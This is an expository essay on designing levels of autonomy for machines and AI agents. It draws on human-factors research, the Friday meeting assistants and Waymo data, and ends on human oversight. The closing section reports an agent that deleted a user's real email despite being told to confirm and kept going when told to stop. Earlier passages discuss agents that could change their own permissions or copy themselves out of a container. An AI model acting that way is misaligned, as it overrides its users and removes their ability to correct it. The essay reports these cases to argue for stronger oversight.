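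In a highly automated plant, the operator's main jobs are to watch the system and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of what the plant has been doing, which comes from running it. The operator therefore has to handle the most difficult situations with little recent practice. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator also has no good way to check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge noted a final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

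Her argument applies to systems that still rely on a person to take over, so a designer can avoid the problem either by automating less or by automating enough to remove the need for a takeover. The problem is worst in a car that drives itself for an hour and then gives its driver a few seconds to respond. It is much less severe in a robotaxi that can always stop safely, although the remote assistants still have to make sense of a scene they had no part in creating.

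### Good days and bad days

Bainbridge reasoned from case studies and psychology. Later researchers tested whether more automation improves normal work but makes breakdowns worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which pooled the results of earlier experiments.

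The analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, or if it also took on a later stage. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the results within each one and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 if every increase went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

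| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and made it harder for people to take over. The results for workload and awareness were in the expected direction, but both were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

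The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose the action themselves. They recommend that people keep some part in decisions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. This advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence by itself.

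The analysis also casts doubt on the popular compromise of a medium level of automation, because it found no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks. The ranking method recorded whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so a designer can't use a tau of −0.34 to predict how many extra seconds an operator will need.

### The view from the control room

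Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning object that most of these experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they count only four of the 18 that tested anyone else. Routine performance improved with automation in one of those four studies, got worse in another and didn't change in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown, and it found no effect.

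In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran a test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures by hand or with a computerised guide at one of three degrees of automation. They found that the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, but found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with a failure.

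Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the computerised guide kept working, and a working guide might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness test asked crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect, and the crews' ratings of their own experience fitted the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces is lacking.

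The objection about the valve is a good one, so the nuclear experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But even if we discount that experiment, we still lack evidence from professionals. An engineer designing a control room should treat the trade-off as a risk and test for it by switching off the automation without warning while trained crews are using it in a simulator.

### When the machine makes no mistakes

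In the Delft experiment, the software partner never broke down or made an error, so any harm from extra autonomy had to come from poor coordination. Johnson and colleagues predicted that the team would perform best at a moderate level of autonomy, above which the partner would become too hard to follow.

Average completion times followed that pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the students were fastest with a less independent partner. But there were four conditions, so about 75% would have been fastest in one of the other three even if autonomy had made no difference, and among 24 students the gap between 75% and 83% is only two people.

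As the machine partner became more independent, it spent much less time idle but visited about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks, so keeping it busy did not make the team more productive. The teams lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them with the most independent partner. When asked which version of the team performed best, 63% of the students chose the one below full independence and 17% chose full independence.

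The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that more autonomy slowed the teams down. It does show that making a perfectly reliable machine more independent can cause more confusion without making its team clearly faster.

### The case against fully autonomous AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the human-factors researchers and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents at all. Their argument has four premises:

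1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. The risks to people rise as they give up control.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond set limits could override the controls people have placed on it.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this, and semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

To support the second premise, they collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. For each value, they judged how benefits and risks change as autonomy rises. They concluded that safety, security and privacy get worse, because an agent with more access and less supervision can leak, delete or spend more before anyone notices. For other values, such as efficiency and helpfulness, they found that both benefits and risks increase. They catalogued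 the possible harms carefully but did not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

The second premise is plausible if everything else stays the same. An agent with access to a company's bank account becomes more dangerous when nobody checks its payments, if the checks were catching mistakes. But other things often change. If a developer follows Safin and Balta's advice and gives an agent less power when people check it less often, the risk need not rise. The premise is also about an agent compared with a more restricted version of itself, but a buyer may be replacing a tired or careless person, in which case risk can fall as people give up control.

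The third premise depends on what counts as full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it in their text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. By the table's definition, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous even if it works in a sealed container and asks permission before running each command. Developers already sell many such agents, and a ban on them would be hard to defend. The argument is much more convincing against an agent that can change its own permissions or copy itself out of its container, because people could lose the ability to correct it.

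Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for human control with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The example supports human judgement where a mistake would be irreversible and people have independent information to check, but it is less relevant to an agent doing a low-stakes task such as renaming files.

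Some supporters of full autonomy expect highly capable AI to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, or to compensate for human irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI. People could still use such systems very widely under that condition. The disagreement is about whether to move from agents that people rarely interrupt to agents that people can't interrupt.

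### When people are too slow, unreliable or in danger

Human control sometimes causes harm. Pilots of F-16 fighters can lose consciousness in a hard turn and fly into the ground. The US Air Force fitted the aircraft with a system that predicts such a collision, takes the controls at the last moment, rolls the wings level and climbs. The system doesn't wait for the pilot's approval, because an unconscious pilot can't give it. It has saved more than ten pilots since 2014.

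Distance causes a similar problem for spacecraft such as the one that NASA's Remote Agent controlled. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the radio delay would also have made controllers miss unexpected chances to observe something.

Danger to people is a weaker reason for making a robot autonomous than for using one in the first place. A bomb-disposal robot keeps a technician away from the explosion even if the technician steers it remotely. A robot needs to decide for itself only when the connection is slow or unreliable, as it may be deep in a mine, or when one person has to direct many robots.

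Driving is the best-documented case of human unreliability. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same five areas over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. It reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, regardless of fault. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) cites a September update that put the reduction at 841 injury crashes. That implies Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

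Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo counts 47 fewer of them up to March, or about three where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, but even the low end would be a large improvement. Deaths are still too rare to compare well, since the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

An outside study supports the general picture with a smaller figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The results were not equally good in every city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.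 Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. The results therefore can't resolve California's concerns about closed freeway lanes and police cars. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

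Within those limits, there is strong evidence that replacing the human driver has made city streets safer. It doesn't show that removing Waymo's remaining staff would make the streets safer still, because the cars had remote assistants available and nobody has published a comparison without them.

### A procedure for deciding

Someone has to decide for each task whether more autonomy is better, because greater autonomy does not improve every machine or make every machine riskier. Four questions cover most of what matters in that decision.

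Deciding whether more autonomy is better involves comparing how well the machine alone, the person alone and the two together do the task in the conditions where they will work. The comparison should include breakdowns, because a machine that improves performance on ordinary days may leave people helpless when a breakdown occurs.

Whether more autonomy is better depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Safin and Balta point out that who authorises an action doesn't affect whether it can be reversed. A sent payment is no easier to recover because a manager approved it. It is often better to make the action easier to undo, for example by having the agent prepare a draft or by holding payments for a day, and then let the agent work freely.

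**How much time is there?** Approval is useful only if a competent person can understand the situation before the chance to act has gone.

**Do people value doing the task themselves?** Someone may want to cook dinner or choose a friend's present even if a machine would do it better. At work, some people resent losing control of their schedules, while others would gladly give it up for a team that runs smoothly. Whoever decides how much autonomy a system has should ask the people it affects.

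The second and third questions can be combined into a rough test. Asking a person to approve an action is worthwhile if

$$p \times c \times H > R$$

where $p$ is the chance that the machine proposes a harmful action, $c$ is the chance that the reviewer stops it, $H$ is the harm it would do, and $R$ is the cost of the review, including delay and any good actions the reviewer blocks by mistake. Designers should estimate $c$ from tests, because reviewers often miss errors.

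Suppose a coding agent will run 200 commands overnight on a copy of an online shop's software. Approving each command would take a programmer 20 seconds, or about 67 minutes in total. If one command in 1,000 damages the copy and repairs take half an hour, even a perfect reviewer would save only six minutes on average, so the programmer should let the agent run without approvals. But if putting the finished code on the live site carries a 2% chance of a fault that would cause 20 hours of work, and a reviewer would catch half of such faults, a review saves 12 minutes on average and is worth doing if it takes five.

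An air-defence system near civilian air routes comes out differently:

| Question | Coding agent on a copy | Air-defence system near civilian air routes |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the task better? | The agent, for repairs that tests can check | The machine tracks faster; the crew can check flight plans and call the aircraft by radio |
| What does a mistake cost? | A damaged copy, which the programmer can replace | Possibly hundreds of lives, which nobody can restore |
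| How much time is there? | All night | Often a minute or more for an aircraft, perhaps seconds for a missile |
| Do people value doing it? | Some enjoy the work, but few want to approve 200 commands | Many people think a human being should take a decision to kill |

The crew should approve every launch against anything that could be an airliner. Some evidence suggests that this also helps them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots who kept control of weapon release while a computer found the target responded faster to a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. The experiment tested pilots, so a navy or air force would need to repeat it with air-defence crews.

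Whether more autonomy is better depends on the circumstances. A coding agent working on a live customer database with no backup should ask before it deletes anything. But if several missiles are 20 seconds away from a ship in empty sea, waiting for approval could kill the crew, and the captain has good reason to let its air-defence system fire by itself until the attack is over.

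## Designing a system whose level of autonomy can change

A system's level of autonomy can change while it runs. For example, a captain might let an air-defence system fire by itself during a missile attack, then make it wait for approval again once the attack is over. The designer of such a system has to decide what can change, who may change it and what triggers the change.

### What can change, and who may change it

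Nine years before the article on the seven myths, Bradshaw and several colleagues wrote a chapter on adjustable autonomy that described four things a designer can adjust about a machine. The examples here are for a coding agent.

| What changes | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the machine is able to do | The developer replaces its AI model with one that understands databases |
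| Possibilities | What its circumstances let it do | An engineer connects it to the live database |
| Permissions | What it may do | The user lets it edit files without asking |
| Obligations | What it must do | A company rule makes it run the tests before it finishes |

These adjustments can be mismatched. An agent that has to run the tests but isn't allowed to run commands will get stuck, and one allowed to repair a database it doesn't understand may wreck it.

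Limits on an agent also differ in how reliably they work. A user who tells an agent not to delete customer records is relying on the agent to obey. If an engineer removes the agent's access to the database, it can't delete the records even if it tries. Safin and Balta recommend building limits of this kind into an agent's tools, so that a tool rejects a forbidden request whatever the AI model does.

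A person, the machine itself or a fixed rule can change the level of autonomy. Researchers call a design "mixed initiative" when either the person or the machine can start a task, hand it over or take it back.

| System | What changes | Who or what changes it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whether it follows its schedule | A resident | Someone turns the dial |
| Robotaxi | Whether it waits for a remote assistant | The driving software | A scene it can't interpret |
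| Air-defence system | Whether it needs approval to fire | The captain | An attack begins or ends |
| Coding agent | Which commands need approval | The user, or the employer's rule | A new task, or a command on a list |

It usually makes sense to let a machine lower its own level of autonomy but to require a person's permission to raise it. A coding agent that stops to ask an unnecessary question wastes a little time, whereas one that can turn off the requirement for approval has no dependable limits. The exception is a machine that has nowhere safe to wait for a person, such as a car halfway across a junction.

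### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, gave a rule for deciding when a machine should take the initiative. The test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used what it had learned from about 1,000 earlier messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

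Horvitz's rule is to choose whatever has the highest expected value. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the appointment. Suppose creating a wanted appointment is worth 1, creating an unwanted one is worth −3 because the user has to notice and remove it, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of acting is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-3) = 4p - 3$$

This is above 0 only when $p$ is greater than 0.75, so an assistant that couldn't ask questions should act above that point and otherwise do nothing.

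Now suppose the assistant can ask the user, who always gives the right answer, and that the interruption subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. Asking is worth $p - 0.1$, because the user gets the appointment if they want it and is interrupted either way.

| Probability that the user wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −2.80 | Do nothing |
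| 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.00 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Act |

The assistant should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and about 0.97, and act alone above that. At 0.9, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking a quick question is better than either.

The upper limit comes from comparing the expected harm of a mistake, $3(1-p)$, with the harm of interrupting the user to ask. This is the earlier test for whether a review is worthwhile, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. If the user is giving a talk and the harm of an interruption is 0.5, the assistant should ask only when $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.83. If that harm is 0.75 or more, asking is never the best choice.

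The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. An assistant that reports 98% confidence but is right 85% of the time will act alone, for an average value of 0.4, when asking would have been worth 0.75. The designer also has to assign a numerical value to annoyance, which varies between users.

Horvitz expected LookOut to guess wrong sometimes and tried to limit the trouble its mistakes caused. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored a question, it waited a while, apologised and disappeared. Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presented the paper to students in 2026 as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

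### Planning for silence

LookOut could give up when nobody answered, because failing to create an appointment did little harm. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California found that an assistant that works for several people can't always give up in this way.

The group gave each member a software assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2002, recount what went wrong. The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group added a time limit, so that Friday would decide for itself after five minutes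 of silence. That led to new failures:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division's director, having drawn too broad a lesson from a few examples.
- Another ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

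In each case the assistant had asked or acted without weighing the consequences. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a planned sequence. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". A plan can also include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by a sensible amount.

To compare plans, they calculate the expected value of each. For a plan that asks a person and takes the decision back at time $T$, the calculation is

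$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + (1 - F)\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

$P(t)$ describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment, and $F$ is their chance of replying before $T$. $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the values of the person's and the agent's decisions, and $W$ is the value lost by keeping everyone waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows why the extra step helps. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's guess is worth −20 on average, because the agent may cancel something important. The user has a 60% chance of replying within five minutes. The delay subtracts 1 on average if the user replies in that time and 2 otherwise. Postponing the meeting subtracts 1 more and gives the user a 90% chance of replying before the delay does any further harm.

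| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | −20 | −20 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (−20 − 2) | −3.4 |
| Ask, postpone after five minutes, ask again, then decide | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × [0.9 × (10 − 3) + 0.1 × (−20 − 3)] | 7.0 |

The real assistants faced 2,800 possible situations for each meeting, and a program worked out the best action in each. It ruled out postponing a meeting four or more times. Users could add their own rules, for example to stop an assistant from moving a meeting to lunchtime.

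Ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually initiated at least half of those delays without being told to. They also chose the speaker for five of seven research meetings and left the other two, which were unusual, to a person. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier disasters recurred.

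The trial had no comparison group, and the designers were among the users, so it can't show how much time the assistants saved. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They also disliked having their location posted on a web page.

The assistants asked for human input most often when changing a meeting would be moderately disruptive. An assistant could act on its own when a change would cause little disruption, because a mistake hardly mattered, and it could confidently leave the meeting alone when a change would be very disruptive.

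The calculation assumes that the designers know how likely people are to reply. That likelihood can change suddenly if many machines ask the same people at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Learning when to act alone

Designers often can't estimate these probabilities before a machine starts work. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes that a machine should learn from people's reactions which decisions it can make alone. The paper's example has four levels: a person does the job, the machine asks before it acts, it acts while a person watches, or it acts with nobody involved.

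The machine starts with a list of the levels of autonomy it may use in each situation. The list should be strict wherever mistakes would be serious. The machine records whether people approve, refuse or override its actions, and uses this to predict what they will do next time. It then picks the level with the smallest total downside, including the demand on people's time. If a level that isn't on the list looks better by this measure, the machine must get a person's permission before trying it.

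Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers parcels around a campus. It had to learn which doors it could open and when it could cross a road. The table shows the percentage of its actions at each level as it repeated one delivery.

| Level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does it | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
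| Asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| Acts under supervision | None | 50% | None | None |
| Acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot stopped asking for approval but still left one action in eight to a person. It learned this from about 275 human responses, most early on. A simulated car that had to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle needed fewer than 60 responses. By the end it had found the best level of autonomy in only about 90% of possible situations, because some situations rarely or never came up.

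"Competence" here means the most efficient level of autonomy for the machine and its supervisor together, so a supervisor who underrates a good robot lowers its competence. Competence also depends on what the robot can perceive. If a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, its supervisor's sensible approvals will look random to it. It will still settle on a level, though possibly a low one.

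Basich and colleagues prove that the machine eventually finds the best level of autonomy for every situation if it encounters each one often enough and its supervisor responds consistently. They add that the supervisor's early mistakes do no lasting harm as long as the machine's abilities stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that keeps the same hardware and software all year, but less so for the many coding agents that get a new AI model every few months.

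### Agents that ask when they detect a risk

Several recent AI agents decide when to ask a person without calculating the value of every plan. Safin and Balta describe one that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organisation and emails each to the right department. An expert once had to approve every email, but the organisation dropped that step as the software became more accurate. The agent now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a set threshold. This resembles Horvitz's rule for asking or acting, but uses one threshold instead of the full calculation.

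Other designs reduce autonomy in response to risk rather than uncertainty. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that returns control to its user in certain high-stakes areas. The researchers also tested the approach on 450 Americans, who each let an AI agent speak for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

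Before the chat, participants supplied real personal details and marked those they didn't want the others to learn. One group had to approve every message the agent wrote. A second group could only watch the agent send messages. For a third group, the agent asked for approval only when a separate AI model detected something sensitive. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the details the agent could see.

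When the agent could see everything, people in the risk-dependent group rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower than people who approved every message, and their trust 0.49 points higher. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. Full autonomy, in which the agent sent everything without approval, made no significant difference to privacy concern or trust.

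The advantage depended on the agent being able to see personal details. When it could see none, the published coefficients imply that privacy concern was about one point higher in the risk-dependent group than among people who approved everything, and that trust was about the same.

The effect on actual leaks is less convincing. Every agent that could see all the details leaked at least one item its user had marked as private. The table shows how many of the roughly 50 people in each of those groups noticed a leak and how many then removed something.

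| Arrangement | Noticed a leak | Removed something |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | 31 | 30 |
| Approve only flagged messages | 34 | 28 |
| Approve nothing | 29 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk-dependent autonomy helped people spot leaks, but the difference was three people, and slightly fewer of them acted on what they saw. The detector also missed about one disclosure in six. A person who approves everything may still catch a leak the detector missed, but under risk-dependent autonomy the agent sends it without showing anyone.

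The experiment therefore supports selective asking as a way to make people comfortable, at least in a short simulated chat, but not as a better way to keep secrets. A company that adopts it for comfort should separately check that the detector is good enough.

### Designing for help instead of handovers

In the methods described so far, either the person or the machine has control of a decision at any moment. Matthew Johnson and colleagues argued in 2011 that levels of autonomy are an incomplete basis for designing teams of people and machines. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out an alternative in which designers begin by asking how the person and the machine could help each other with every part of the job.

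The method is based on interdependence. IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where Johnson worked, divides this into required and opportunistic kinds. A robot that can't recognise a valve requires help. If it usually recognises the valve, the interdependence is opportunistic, because the robot doesn't require help but a glance from its operator could still prevent an error. A designer who thinks only about who should do the job is likely to plan for required help but overlook these opportunities.

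Three requirements follow:

- Observability: each side can see the other's state and what it knows about the task.
- Predictability: each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

The requirements apply in both directions, so a robot may also need to detect whether its operator is looking at the screen. The software partner in the Delft experiment did not meet the first two requirements in its most independent setting.

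Designers work out what to build by filling in an interdependence table. For each step of a job, they rate whether the performer can do it reliably, can do it with some risk of failure, needs help or can't do it at all. They then rate whether a teammate's help is necessary, would improve reliability, would save time or is impossible. The table below applies the method to a robot that has to close a valve in a damaged building, using words instead of the original's colours for the ratings.

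| Step | Robot as performer | Operator as helper | What to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Can do it, but may pick the wrong object | Improves reliability | A camera picture with the robot's guess marked, and a way to correct it |
| Walk to it | Reliable on a flat floor, not on rubble | Improves reliability | A preview of the planned footsteps, and a way to move one |
| Grip the handle | Needs help choosing where to hold it | Necessary | A model hand that the operator can place on the picture |
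| Turn the handle | Can do it reliably | Saves time if the hand slips | A display of force and wrist angle, and a stop button |
| Check that the leak has stopped | Can't do it alone | Necessary | A camera that either of them can point |

If designers simply divided the steps of the task between the robot and the operator, they would probably assign walking and turning to the robot and give the operator no way to help with either. The table shows that the operator might save the robot from a fall by moving one badly placed footstep, without steering it across the room.

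IHMC used the approach in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the Pentagon's research agency ran from 2012 to 2015 after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Human operators guided robots through disaster-response tasks over deliberately poor connections. IHMC won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the physical trials that December. It came second again in the 2015 final, where its robot completed all eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs.

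These results show that a team using the method can do very well under pressure, but not that the method caused the success, because the teams also differed in their engineers, robots and practice. The South Korean team won the final partly because its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it less likely to fall.

Coactive design competes less with adjustable autonomy than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a finished table shows several ways to divide each step and the team still has to choose among them as conditions change. The method's advantage is that it shows what people need in order to help, which a calculation of who should decide leaves out. But filling in such a table for a large system takes a long time. Help is also useful only if there's time to give it, so in the last ten seconds before a missile hits a ship, the crew need a setting they chose beforehand.

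### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman goes further and rejects the idea that people must lose control as machines do more. In the 1990s he was a leading advocate of tools that users operate directly, which put him on one side of the debate that Horvitz hoped to bridge. In 2020 he proposed replacing the single scale from manual to automatic with two dimensions, computer automation and human control, each of which can be low or high.

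A digital camera has high automation and high human control. It sets the focus and exposure in a fraction of a second, while the photographer chooses the subject, sees a preview, decides when to press the button and can delete the result. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano involves low automation and high human control, which is what players want. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both, but warns against too much of either.

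On the two-axis diagram by Bradshaw and colleagues, that combination would fall roughly in the "under-reliance" corner, where a capable machine has little freedom. The two views conflict less than this suggests, because they involve different kinds of control. NASA's engineers controlled the early Mars rovers step by step, whereas a photographer controls the camera through a preview and a button without thinking about the lens motor.

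Shneiderman's argument works well for a whole task, in which people can control some parts while the machine automates others, but at any single moment designers still have to choose between human control and automation. For example, an air-defence system either has to wait for an officer's approval before it launches an interceptor or can launch without it. No interface can give both the officer and the system full authority over that launch.

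For a coding agent, this approach would mean showing the plan before work starts, letting the user change it at any point, and making every edit easy to undo. The agent could then do nearly all of the programming while the user controlled the outcome. Frequent approval requests would add less control than they appear to, since people tire of them and start approving without reading.

### Confusion about who is in charge

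People can get any changeable setting wrong. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descended far too steeply toward Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the pilots had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the display looked much the same in both modes. Airbus later changed the display to make the difference clearer.

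People can also be unsure whose instructions to follow. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen, Germany. A controller told one crew to descend, but their onboard collision-warning system signalled them to climb. They followed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, writes that such warning systems moved authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people to machines. Rules now require pilots to follow the warning system if it contradicts the controller.

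A coding agent's user can make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent will ask before deleting something, not knowing that a colleague turned approvals off that morning. A small label such as "auto" is easy to overlook, while "Will delete files without asking" is harder to misread because it describes what will happen if the user does nothing.

### Handovers that come too late

A machine often gives up control just when the job is hardest. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over without reliable speed readings, misjudged the situation and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

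More warning would help, but a machine can't always foresee the failure. A safer design places the decision at a point where the machine can still wait. In the simulated overtaking test by Basich and colleagues, the car had to get permission before it entered the oncoming lane. Once in that lane, it couldn't stop and wait for a reply, so a person had to be supervising already, ready to override it.

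Scerri and colleagues' time-buying step serves the same purpose. A robotaxi can slow down, an office assistant can postpone a meeting and a coding agent can save its work and stop. If a machine has no such step, its designers shouldn't count on a handover to make it safe.

### Levels that only rise

Permissions tend to accumulate. A user who is tired of approving harmless commands clicks "always allow", and after months without trouble sees no point in changing it back. Meanwhile, the agent may have gained a new model, new tools and access to more important files.

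Learning can make this worse. The system that Basich and colleagues designed gets human feedback only when it asks for it or works under supervision. Once their simulated car was passing obstacles entirely alone, people gave it no further information. If its cameras had then slowly deteriorated, the method would have had no human overrides to learn from and so no way to learn that it should return to a lower level. The document-sorting agent has a related weakness. Its threshold catches documents that it classifies with low confidence, but not a new kind of document that it confidently sends to the wrong department.

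An outsider can sometimes reverse the trend, as California's regulator did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Most companies that use AI agents have no outsider monitoring them for this, so they need to build in a way to reduce autonomy. They can make each permission expire after a few months and cancel it whenever a developer changes the model or adds a tool. For the document sorter, an expert could also check a random one in 50 of the documents it sorted confidently, and bring back routine approval if the errors rise above an agreed rate.

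## Checking that human oversight has an effect

A person can have the formal power to refuse everything a machine proposes and still have no effect on the outcome. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). An air-defence crew that works like this is in the loop but doesn't prevent mistaken launches.

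### What an overseer needs

Oversight has an effect when a person's answer sometimes changes what happens, usually for the better. To have this effect, the person needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to stay attentive.

Requests for approval often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the agent's request gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a clear description of one action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie somewhere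 else. For example, copying a customer list into a folder is harmless unless an earlier step made the folder public.

Competence means knowing the work well enough to recognise a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and argues that long use of them erodes the skills overseers rely on. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence about AI is preliminary, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a programmer who hasn't written database code for a year will be slower to spot a bad database change.

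Human overseers need enough time to understand the situation as well as to intervene. Their authority must also include a control that works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. She knew what was wrong and had the authority to stop the agent, but no technical mechanism enforced her instructions.

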